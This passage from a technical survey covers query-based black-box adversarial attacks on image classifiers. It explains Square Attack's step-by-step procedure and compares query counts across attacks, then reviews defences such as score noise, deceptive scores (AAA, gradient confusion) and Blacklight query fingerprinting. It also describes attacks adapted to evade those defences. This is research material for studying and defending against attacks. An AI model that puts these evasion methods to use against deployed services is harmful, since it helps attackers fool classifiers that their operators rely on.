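Most of the savings reported so far were measured against an older attack or a weakened version of the same attack. A stronger baseline is random search, which changes random parts of the image and keeps the changes that help, without recording where they were. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues designed such an attack in *Square Attack*, and researchers still compare new score-based attacks with it.

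### How Square Attack works

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker does the following.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each colour in each stripe shifts by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Look up the side length of the next square in a fixed schedule.
3. Place the square at random, draw +ε or −ε for each of the three colours, and set the perturbation inside the square to those values.
4. Query the image. If the score of the correct label has fallen relative to the best wrong label, keep the square. Otherwise put back what was there before.
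5. Return to step 2 until the top label is wrong or the queries run out.

With a limit of 10,000 queries, each square initially covers 5% of the image, and the attacker halves that area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On an image 224 pixels wide, the square's side shrinks from 50 pixels to 35 after 10 queries, 18 after 200 and 3 after 8,000.

The attacker stores the current perturbation and the best score so far, but nothing about positions, so a square that has just helped does not make the next one more likely to land nearby. The stored perturbation can still prevent one kind of wasted query. When a small square falls inside an area where the perturbation has a uniform colour, there is a one in eight chance that the attacker draws the same three signs again, which would leave the image unchanged. The attacker can detect this without a query and draw again.

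The attack relies on step size and the shape of the change instead of a map. Nearly every value sits at +ε or −ε from the first query on, so the steps are large. A convolutional filter responds most strongly when all the pixels under it change, so a good shape contains as many complete filter positions as possible. With 64 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, an 8 × 8 square contains 36 such positions, a 4 × 16 rectangle contains 28, and a 2 × 32 strip contains none. The paper proves that, for a given area, squares or near-squares contain the most.

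### Query counts beside attacks with a record

*Square Attack* compares the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks. The figures for the parsimonious attack come from its own paper, which covered only Inception-v3.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
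|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| Parsimonious attack | 1.5%, 722, 237 | not reported | not reported |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

On Inception-v3, Square Attack used on average about a quarter as many queries as the parsimonious attack and a fifth as many as the bandit attack. It also failed less often. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages become 226 for Square Attack, 861 for the parsimonious attack and 1,264 for the bandit attack.

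Of the three, the parsimonious attack is the most similar to Square Attack, since it also sets square blocks to +ε or −ε. It differs mainly in using a fixed grid and storing each block's gain. The attacker uses queries to measure 64 blocks before switching the first one, and by then Square Attack has already fooled more than half of the images.

### Shape, step size and starting point

The paper also removes the design choices one at a time on the ResNet-50. Every version fooled all the images, so the means are directly comparable.

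| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | independent for every value | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered | independent for every value | random | 393 | 132 |
| scattered | one per colour | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | independent for every value | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 | 16 |
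| square | one per colour | random | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the same number of pixels into a square cuts the mean number of queries by 78%, from 339 to 73. That saving is far larger than the 30% that Ilyas and colleagues gained from memory in the bandit attack, or the 6% to 17% that Li and colleagues gained from PPBA's counts.

Even a simple random search that changes scattered pixels with independent signs needs about 400 queries, while the bandit attack needed 727 on the same network despite using both a running gradient estimate and tiles. The two methods differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is that the random search changes pixels by the maximum allowed amount throughout, while the bandit attack moves the image in small steps. When a paper introduces a record together with large blocks and full-sized steps, it is therefore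 easy to mistake savings from the blocks and steps for savings from the record.

A record of the gradient can even make an attack weaker. In some classifiers, the gradient of the loss is a poor guide for the attack, a problem called gradient masking. With an ℓ2 limit of 2.0, an adversarially trained MNIST network kept 80.1% accuracy under the bandit attack, 59.8% under PGD with 100 restarts (which uses the true gradient), and 16.7% under Square Attack.

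Other comparisons favour the record. Oe and colleagues tested mostly adversarially trained classifiers, and the parsimonious attack beat Square Attack on nearly every network at 1,000 queries. BruSLeAttack, which records single pixels, beat the random search Sparse-RS by 21 points in one targeted test. Random changes succeed less often against adversarially trained classifiers or when only a few pixels may change, so a record can save more queries in those cases.

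### Averages, iterations and running time

Averaging queries over only the successful attacks can reverse a ranking. Under an ℓ2 limit on Inception-v3, the wave-pattern version of SimBA averaged 651 queries per success and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that SimBA, Square Attack and the bandit attack all fooled, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the limit per image, the averages over all images are about 3,970 for SimBA and 1,730 for Square Attack.

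Iteration counts can also be mistaken for query counts. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports 1,247 iterations for its own method on 100 MNIST images and 887 for Square Attack. Its method tests ten candidates per iteration and Square Attack tests one, so the comparison in queries is closer to 12,470 against 887. The paper states the population size and notes that the two methods have different objectives and stopping rules. The query count also doesn't reflect that its method's final perturbation is about half as large (4.68 against 9.76 in ℓ2 norm).

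Running time also matters. Suya and colleagues compared attacks that only use surrogates and found that one method looked slightly worse than another after 100 iterations but better after 30 minutes, because each of its iterations took about half as long. They recommend reporting local running time beside query counts for query-based attacks too. The advice applies especially to attacks that train on their record. RIBA's attacker makes 160 model updates after every query, while Square Attack's only draws a square. The extra computation adds little to the total time when the attacker is waiting on a remote service, but a lot when a developer is testing thousands of images on a local model.

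### Tuning, starting points and easy targets

Krone and colleagues tuned every setting of RIBA on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, then ran the competing attacks with the settings suggested for them. This tuning may explain some of RIBA's lead over Square Attack on that network, since the lead disappears in the ImageNet averages.

Tuning can affect the number of queries more than the record does. When Krone and colleagues computed the reward from raw probabilities instead of their logarithms, RIBA's mean rose from 107 to 579 queries, although the attacker stored the same number of earlier answers. The logarithm magnifies small changes in the output, which gives the critic more to learn from.

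Starting from adversarial examples made on surrogate models can save so many queries that it hides the effect of the rest of an attack. Suya and colleagues repeated a test in which ODS-RGF, an attack that takes its query directions from four surrogate models, averaged 1,242 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,317. They then used the same surrogates to make adversarial examples first, and ran Square Attack only on the images where these failed to fool the target. The average fell to 117 queries. If the remaining images took the usual 2,317 each, only about 5% of images needed any search. An attack that uses both a record of past queries and a surrogate start, such as DP-TRAE, should therefore be compared with a random search that has the same start.

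Extra information doesn't guarantee a better attack. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a service that returns only the top label and its probability. In targeted attacks, the adapted attack beat the earlier method for that setting, but an attack that used only the label mostly did better than both. An attacker can likewise make poor use of the information in a record of past queries.

A record of past queries saves little when the target is easy to attack. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median is one query, so its starting stripes alone fool the network on at least half of the images. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most methods, as measured by average queries divided by success rate. Many comparisons in this field still use the older networks, where most attacks end before the attacker has learned much.

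### What a common benchmark shows

Zheng and colleagues ran all of their attacks in a single codebase, which removes some of these problems. Among score-based attacks without surrogates, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter was the best gradient estimator. MCG, which uses surrogates, did best overall. In untargeted label-only attacks on a ResNet-50 under an ℓ∞ limit, random search was more efficient than gradient estimation.

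Across five random sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per class, the methods ranked in the same order and their averages barely changed, although results for single images varied widely. Images far from any class boundary took many queries under every method.

The benchmark compares complete attacks, so it can't show what a record adds within one of them. Its code would make that easier to test because it splits each query-based attack into a starting point, a query, a rule for making the next change and a rule for accepting it. A researcher could replace only the rule for making the next change.

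### Population-based optimisers in 2026

An evolutionary optimiser keeps a different kind of record, a population of perturbations with their scores, and builds new candidates from it. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) tested seven general-purpose evolutionary optimisers against a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Each optimiser had a population of 500 and ran for up to 500 iterations, or up to about 250,000 queries per run.

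On ImageNet with ε = 0.1, the classical evolutionary algorithm fooled the network on 90% of images when the objective included a small penalty on the perturbation's size, and on 55% without the penalty. No method succeeded at ε = 0.01. The success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests the tests used about 20 images, so one image would change a rate by five points.

The study reports speed as the number of queries to the first success, but the figure is almost certainly a number of iterations, because without the penalty it is exactly 1.0, with no variation, for nearly every method and limit. If so, almost all of those successes came in the first iteration, when the optimiser had hardly any results to learn from. With the penalty, the evolutionary algorithm took 4.5 iterations on average, or roughly 2,250 queries.

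Square Attack needed a mean of 73 queries on a ResNet-50 at half that ε and fooled every image. The ratio is only rough, because the networks differ and Zarzecki and Arabas ran all seven of their methods with default settings and did not include Square Attack. Their optimisers treat each of the 150,528 values in an image as separate, which is probably the main reason for the gap. Storing hundreds of scored perturbations does not make up for ignoring that neighbouring pixels act together.

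Their other experiment helps explain why random search works so well. They ran a simple local search many times on the same image with different random seeds, and it found different successful perturbations. Some regions were unused in every run, and others were used in only some. An attacker could save queries by using a record to avoid the regions that no run used, but an attacker who needs just one of many solutions will often find one without a record.

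### STROKE and elaborate optimisation

Gupta and colleagues make a similar comparison for visible changes. Their attack, STROKE, draws strokes at random and keeps the best of every 25, while IMPACT evolves irregular patches. The comparison in the earlier section used figures that Gupta and colleagues copied from IMPACT's paper. They also reran both attacks on the same images and hardware, along with Patch-RS, the version of Sparse-RS that places a single patch. The target was a ResNet-50, with 2% of the image covered and a limit of 10,000 queries.

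| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, failures counted as 10,000 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

The copied average for IMPACT in this setting was 1,044 queries, so the rerun shrinks STROKE's lead from 24% to 5%. On ViT-B/16 the rerun average was higher instead. Patch-RS averaged 1,524 queries in the copied figures and 2,915 when Gupta and colleagues ran it. That difference between two runs of the same attack is larger than most of the savings that papers credit to a record. The clearest result is that STROKE runs about 100 times faster than IMPACT.

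The coverage limits are not quite equal either, because STROKE applies its limit to the average over a batch and the rival attacks apply theirs to each image.

Gupta and colleagues' ablation of the replacement stage compared versions that could use different numbers of queries. Replacement raised success from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage. The version without it stops once the strokes cover the allowed area, which takes about 14 strokes of 36 pixels, or 350 queries, while the full version can use 10,000. The 20.6-point gain therefore combines the effects of replacement and up to 9,650 more queries.

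At 2% coverage, STROKE fooled Swin-B on 98.4% of images with an average of 780 queries, DeiT-B (another transformer) on 99.8% with 592, and ConvNeXt-B on 99.6% with 653. All three averages are below the 796 for the ResNet-50, so the newer networks are no harder to fool with visible strokes, although they were harder to fool in Zheng and colleagues' tests with small ℓ∞ changes.

Stroke shape matters on ViT-B/16, where circles averaged 744 queries and thin rectangles of the same area averaged 1,067. On the ResNet-50, a 6 × 6 square averaged 1,485 queries and a circle of nearly the same area averaged 742, but these shapes are so alike that some other difference between the runs probably explains the gap.

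Evidence on vision-language models such as CLIP is limited. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) compared three ways of choosing the next image against CLIP on 300 images, with 3,000 steps each. Two altered earlier inputs, and the third chose at random. The random method had the lowest value on both of the paper's measures at ε = 8/255 and 16/255. However, neither measure counts the queries needed for a successful attack, so the result doesn't show that random search needs fewer queries on CLIP. In Xu and colleagues' label-only tests, momentum cut the distance on CLIP by a third, which suggests that memory helps.

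### Which ablations isolate the record

To measure how many queries the record saves, a test has to remove the record and change nothing else. The table sorts the main attacks from earlier sections by how closely their published tests meet this condition.

| Attack | Closest published test | Result | Isolates the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPBA | uniform draws instead of counts | 6% to 17% fewer queries | yes |
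| Reuse of the last gradient estimate (Cheng and colleagues) | same attack without reuse | 38% fewer queries on MNIST | yes |
| ZoVH | no reuse of old queries | about a quarter fewer iterations | yes, but in iterations |
| ZOO | uniform instead of importance sampling | 13% fewer queries | yes, but on one image |
| Bandit attack | NES, which starts a new estimate at each step | 30% fewer queries on shared successes | nearly: NES also uses 50 times as many queries per step |
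| ARS-OPT | Sign-OPT, without momentum | up to 65% shorter distance | partly: the step-size rule also differs |
| AHA | learning only from failures | distance of 6.95 instead of 6.20 | partly: the memory is never off |
| MAE-BA | different expansion sizes and return rates | success rises, then falls with size | partly: the memory is never off |
| BruSLeAttack | Sparse-RS with the same fixed colours | up to 21 points more success | partly: the schedule also differs |
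| Yatsura and colleagues | square sizes set by hand | up to 20% lower robust accuracy | no |
| RIBA | fewer training steps per query | 107 queries instead of 120 | no |
| Parsimonious, LocSearchAdv, PAR, Superpixel Attack | none | none | no |

In tests that isolate the record's effect, the saving is between 6% and 38%. None of these tests attacked a transformer or an adversarially trained classifier, the targets where a record could help most.

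### A test with the record on, off and shuffled

Square Attack would make a good base for a cleaner experiment, because without a record it is already the strongest simple rival. The researcher divides the image into a grid of, say, 7 × 7 cells and gives each cell a weight that rises when a square centred there helps. The attacker then runs three versions:

- **On:** draw the cell for the next square in proportion to the weights.
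- **Off:** draw every cell with equal probability, as in the published attack.
- **Shuffled:** pair each cell with another at random before the attack starts. When a square helps in one cell, raise the weight of its partner.

All three versions use the same images, stripes, square sizes, colours, acceptance rule and query limit. In the shuffled version, the attacker still favours some cells, but for reasons unrelated to where the squares helped. If this version does as well as the one with the record on, the gain comes from uneven sampling rather than the stored locations. The pairing has to stay fixed throughout the attack, because a new shuffle before every draw would make each cell equally likely, as in the version with the record off.

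Another control would give the attacker the weights learned on a different image. Objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so the record may do little more than steer the attacker away from the edges, and an attacker could know to do that before making any queries.

The same design works for other attacks. For MAE-BA, the version without a record would widen a random block on every fifth iteration. For RIBA, the shuffled version would train the critic on the stored perturbations with their rewards shuffled. The researcher should tune every version on separate images, since the best step or block size may change without the record.

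The test also needs enough images, because query counts vary widely. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* reports a mean of 2,209 queries for Square Attack on ImageNet, with a spread of 2,001. With that much variation, a comparison of two separate groups of 100 images could reliably detect a difference of about 40%, but detecting a saving of 15% would take about 700 images per version. Running all three versions on the same images should lower that number, because some of the variation comes from differences in how hard the images are. The targets should include a transformer and an adversarially trained classifier, with limits tight enough that a typical attack lasts hundreds of queries, which gives the attacker time to build up a record and use it.

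## How noise and query monitoring limit the use of past results

Every attack described so far relies on the service continuing to return accurate answers. A defender can alter the scores so that the attacker records wrong values, or log incoming queries to detect an attack in progress and stop answering.

### How much noise spoils a ranking

The simplest alteration is rounding. Suppose a service reports probabilities to two decimal places, and a change to some region of the image lowers the true probability by 0.002. The reported probability changes only if the true one crosses a rounding boundary, which happens about one time in five. It then falls by 0.01, five times the true drop. The other four times, the attacker records no effect. Repeating the query doesn't help, because the same image always gives the same rounded number.

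Random noise is easier to analyse. Let the service add noise with standard deviation s to each probability it returns. The attacker measures a region's effect by subtracting one answer from another, so the noise in the effect is s·√2. If the true fall is Δ, the chance that the measured change has the wrong sign is

Φ(−Δ / (s·√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Comparing two regions takes four answers, and the noise in the comparison is 2s. The table uses two invented regions, a strong one that lowers the probability by 0.010 and a weak one that lowers it by 0.002.

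| Noise in each answer (s) | Weak region: wrong sign | Strong region: wrong sign | Weak region ranked above strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.003 | 32% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 44% | 24% | 34% |
| 0.03 | 48% | 41% | 45% |

Noise of 0.01 is mild compared with the noise in published defences. Javeri and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If the correct label has a probability of 0.90, raising its logit by 1 gives a probability of 0.96, and lowering it by 1 gives 0.77.

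A longer list makes the problem worse. Suppose the attacker tests 100 regions at s = 0.01, one strong and 99 weak. The strong region ranks first in only about 4% of attacks. The highest measured effect is typically about 0.037, but the region that produced it almost always has a true effect of 0.002.

### How one false entry misleads later steps

An attacker who trusts that top entry will go back and search around the region. In the earlier example, the eight neighbours of a sensitive region contained 3.2 sensitive regions on average. Around a false find they contain only 0.8, the same as anywhere else, so testing them is no better than testing other regions. These tests are also noisy and can add more false entries to the record. A false low entry can make the attacker miss a useful region. In the parsimonious attack, for example, a useful block with a negative first reading may never be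 measured again at that scale.

Noise also affects Square Attack, a random search method, because it stores the best score so far. If the true probability is 0.90 but noise lowers the reading to 0.87, the attack will reject most real improvements smaller than 0.03 until noise produces another low reading. Measuring the current image again before each step would fix this but double the number of queries per step.

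In the bandit attack, a false measurement adds a random direction to the running gradient estimate. These errors partly cancel over many rounds, but under an ℓ2 limit the attacker never removes any of them from the estimate.

### Noise added to the image

Defenders more often add noise to the image before classifying it. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) gives an example with a single input value. The attacker wants to compare the outputs at 1.000 and 1.001, but the service adds 0.08 to the first input and −0.03 to the second. The attacker therefore compares the outputs at 1.080 and 0.971, a step about a hundred times too long and in the wrong direction.

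The noise also slightly lowers accuracy, because it sometimes changes the label of a legitimate user's image. Byun and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on pixel values between 0 and 1, reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 75.47%. At 0.02, accuracy was 73.91%.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that the defence depends on the ratio ν/μ, where ν is the size of the defender's noise and μ is the size of the attacker's test change. Their bound for random search says that noise reverses an accept-or-reject decision with a probability of at most

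2·L₀·ν·√d / |h|

L₀ is the limit on how fast the loss can change, d is the number of values in the image, and h is the true change in the loss. An upper bound can't show that the defence works, since the real probability might be much smaller, but the experiments agree with the general idea. Attackers who make large changes are less affected by noise.

### What repeated measurement costs

The attacker can query the same image M times and average the results, which divides the noise by √M. At s = 0.01, they need M = 25 to put the two invented regions in the right order about 98% of the time. Measuring 100 regions then takes 5,000 queries instead of 200, which is half of a typical 10,000-query budget. Even then, the strong region ranks first among the 100 only about 60% of the time.

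Qin and colleagues tested averaging on ImageNet against input noise of 0.02, keeping the total budget at 10,000 queries. The table gives the share of images on which each attack failed.

| Attack | One query per measurement | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| Bandit attack | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| Parsimonious attack | 66.6% | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| NES | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |

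Averaging halved Square Attack's failures but slightly increased those of the parsimonious attack, probably because that attack has to measure so many blocks before it can change any. Giving NES ten times as many queries reduced its failure rate only from 76.2% to 69.1%.

Byun and colleagues add that averaging may never recover the true score. Their example is F(x) = xᵀx, the sum of the squared inputs. At zero, its average under input noise is d·σ², or about 15 for a 224 × 224 colour image with σ = 0.01, while the true value is 0. But noise raises this function's average by the same amount at every input, so the error cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another. An error would distort a ranking only if it varied from image to image, and real networks may well produce some errors that do.

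### Scores that mislead on purpose

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, replaced noise with deliberate deception. Their defence, AAA, works on the margin, the gap between the top two logits. In its linear version, it divides the margin's range into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverses the direction within each one:

reported margin = 2·⌊L/τ⌋·τ + τ − L

where L is the true margin. If the attacker lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attacker discards a useful change. The label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, AAA raised a network's accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack from 0.09% to 80.59%, while adversarial training reached 67.44%. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall, and the reported confidence matched the true accuracy slightly better than before.

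An attacker who suspects the reversal can exploit it. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) attacked a RegNet-Y network on ImageNet images that it originally classified correctly. With linear AAA, the network kept 79.9% accuracy against the standard Square Attack, but only 17.5% against a version that could change its search direction. With a smoother version of AAA, accuracy was 61.7% against the standard attack and 41.5% against the modified one. The defence proposed in the paper breaks the reported margin into a staircase of short, disconnected pieces, which is loosely similar to rounding. With it, the network kept at least 66.3% accuracy against all four versions of Square Attack tested.

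### The gradient confusion defence

Javeri and colleagues propose a defence of their own that controls the direction in which the attacker's measurements point. For each query, the service solves

minimise ⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩ subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

Here ŷ holds the true probabilities and ỹ the ones the service returns. The loss f is the top probability minus the second, and f̃ is the same loss computed from ỹ. A small or negative inner product means that an attacker who relies on the returned scores is led away from the useful direction. The service calculates this from the network's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each logit changes with each pixel. It then adjusts the result, if necessary, to keep the top label the same. On ImageNet it alters only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling them.

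The table gives success rates against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 within 1,000 queries. Random logit scaling multiplies all the logits by a random number between 0.5 and 10. The first two attacks have an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, and BruSLeAttack has a sparsity limit.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Bandit attack | Square Attack | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 98.0% | 99.4% | 79.8% |
| noise on the image | 1% | 41.5% | 80.5% | 82.9% |
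| noise on the logits | 0.6% | 47.7% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| random logit scaling | 0% | 25.1% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| AAA | 0.1% | 38.1% | 43.4% | 66.8% |
| gradient confusion | 0% | 28.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% |

The defence does not reduce accuracy and adds about 15% to the time per query, but it distorts the probabilities considerably. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the average ℓ1 distance between true and returned probabilities was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for noise added to the image. A distance of 0.58 means 29 percentage points of probability moved from some labels to others. It also exceeds the limit of ξ = 0.5, probably because the defence applies the limit before rescaling. A customer who uses the confidence scores, and not just the label, would notice the distortion.

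It is not fully clear how the defence works. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction given by the returned scores was about 25° to 28° away from the true gradient. By the main term of the paper's bound, an angle θ reverses a share θ/180° of accept-or-reject decisions, or about 15% here. Errors at this rate would slow Square Attack, but they seem too rare to cut its success from 99% to 31%. The service solves a separate problem for each image, so scores for neighbouring images may also change abruptly in ways the angle doesn't measure.

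Averaging doesn't help against this defence because the same image always gets the same answer. On a ViT-B/16, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images in its standard form, 24.0% when it used ten queries per measurement, and 30.1% when it was adapted to deceptive scores. Against AAA, the adapted version succeeded on 40.5% of images, compared with 26.7% for the standard attack.

### Which attacks lose the most

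The bandit attack, which carries a gradient estimate from step to step, loses more success than Square Attack under every defence in the table. The gap is widest for noise on the image, which cuts the bandit attack's success by more than half and Square Attack's by a fifth. Keeping a record of past results can't fully explain the bandit attack's larger loss, because BruSLeAttack keeps counts for every pixel and noise on the image didn't hurt it.

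Qin and colleagues ran more attacks against noise of 0.02 on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, tuning each attack to cope with the noise.

| Attack | What the attacker stores | Failures without noise | Failures with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | best score | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| NES | nothing between steps | 0.0% | 24.5% |
| Bandit attack | gradient estimate | 2.0% | 53.6% |
| Parsimonious attack | gain of each block | 0.0% | 54.0% |
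| SimBA | latest score and used directions | 28.1% | 61.2% |

NES and the bandit attack both estimate gradients, but the bandit attack, which reuses past results, failed about twice as often. NES averages many queries before each step, which also averages the noise, while the bandit attack takes a step after every two queries. SimBA also failed often, though it keeps no record of which regions mattered. SimBA and the bandit attack make small changes, while Square Attack and BruSLeAttack change pixels by large amounts. How much the score changes per query probably matters more than whether the attacker stores the result.

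Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, adding noise to the image raised accuracy under Square Attack from 0.09% to 49.15%, but under the bandit attack only from 41.03% to 41.65%. Even without noise, the bandit attack often failed under that tighter limit and 2,500 queries, so the noise had fewer successful attacks to prevent. Fu and colleagues left the bandit attack out of their tests because it was too weak to give meaningful results.

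None of these defence studies runs the same attack with and without its record, so they can't separate the record's effect from that of step size. They also don't test PPBA, RIBA or MAE-BA, which rely on stored results in different ways. Du and colleagues tested MAE-BA against preprocessing using finished images, so their test doesn't show how noise in the record affects the attack. The gradient confusion tests also leave out the random search Sparse-RS, the natural comparison for BruSLeAttack.

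### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A service can also leave its scores alone and look for the attack itself. An attacker who changes one region at a time sends long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. Comparing every new image with every stored one would be too slow, however. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, measured 23 minutes for one ImageNet-sized image against a million others. Their detector compares short fingerprints instead:

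1. Round each pixel value to a coarse scale with steps of 50, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. Write the image as one long row of numbers and slide a window along it, 50 numbers wide for ImageNet.
3. Turn the contents of each window into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same contents. A secret value mixed into the calculation stops outsiders from predicting it.
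4. Sort the hashes and keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint, then refuse to answer it.

If an attacker changes an 8 × 8 block in a 224 × 224 image, only about 0.4% of the windows overlap the block, so the new fingerprint will usually match the previous one almost completely. The fingerprints of a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes, and the service clears them periodically, for example once a day.

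Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks of up to 100,000 queries each. It detected all five before they succeeded, and none succeeded when the service rejected the flagged queries.

| Attack | ImageNet: queries flagged | ImageNet: queries before detection | CIFAR-10: queries flagged | CIFAR-10: queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious attack | 99.9% | 2 | 99.6% | 2 |
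| NES, with scores | 97.6% | 3 | 98.4% | 2 |
| NES, labels only | 95.2% | 6 | 98.4% | 2 |
| HopSkipJump | 98.3% | 7 | 96.4% | 6 |
| Boundary Attack | 94.9% | 48 | 68.8% | 28 |

An earlier detector flagged less than 2% of the queries on CIFAR-10, partly because it cleared its history after each detection. At least 78% of attacks still succeeded against it.

Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images, but that could still mean up to 1,000 refusals a day for a service with a million daily queries. Those images came from standard test sets, which contain few near-duplicates, so a customer who submits successive frames of a video might trigger the detector much more often.

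A record of past results gives the attacker little protection against query monitoring, because saving a third of 1,000 queries doesn't help if the service flags the second one. When Li and colleagues cut their recorded attacks to ten queries each, Blacklight still caught all of the parsimonious attacks and 95% of the NES attacks that used scores. Researchers have defeated detectors that rely on query history, though, so these figures apply to attackers who don't plan for detection.

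### How visible the finished image is

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested instead whether an attack can be detected from the final image. They trained a classifier to separate altered from original images by their frequency patterns, using 150 images per attack. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random altered image above a random original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.96 for Square Attack, 0.73 for the wave-pattern version of SimBA, 0.63 for the pixel version, and 0.50 for ECLIPSE, the attack they designed.

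In ECLIPSE, the attacker keeps a record similar to the others in this report, storing the measured gradient at each sampled pixel. The attacker then blurs the stored values so that each one also informs the estimates for neighbouring pixels. Blurring reduced the median number of queries by 37%, from 12,870 to 8,125. Both versions store the same measurements, so the comparison tests how the attacker uses them.

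Panebianco and colleagues also asked 127 people to rate how altered the images looked. About 63% of ratings for ECLIPSE were "not altered" or "slightly visible", compared with 9% for Square Attack and 82% for wave-pattern SimBA. But a service that compares queries would have thousands of chances to detect an ECLIPSE attack before it received the finished image, and the study didn't test ECLIPSE against such a detector. The 2020 version of *Blacklight* didn't test Square Attack or the bandit attack, so neither study shows whether query monitoring detects guided attacks sooner than random search.
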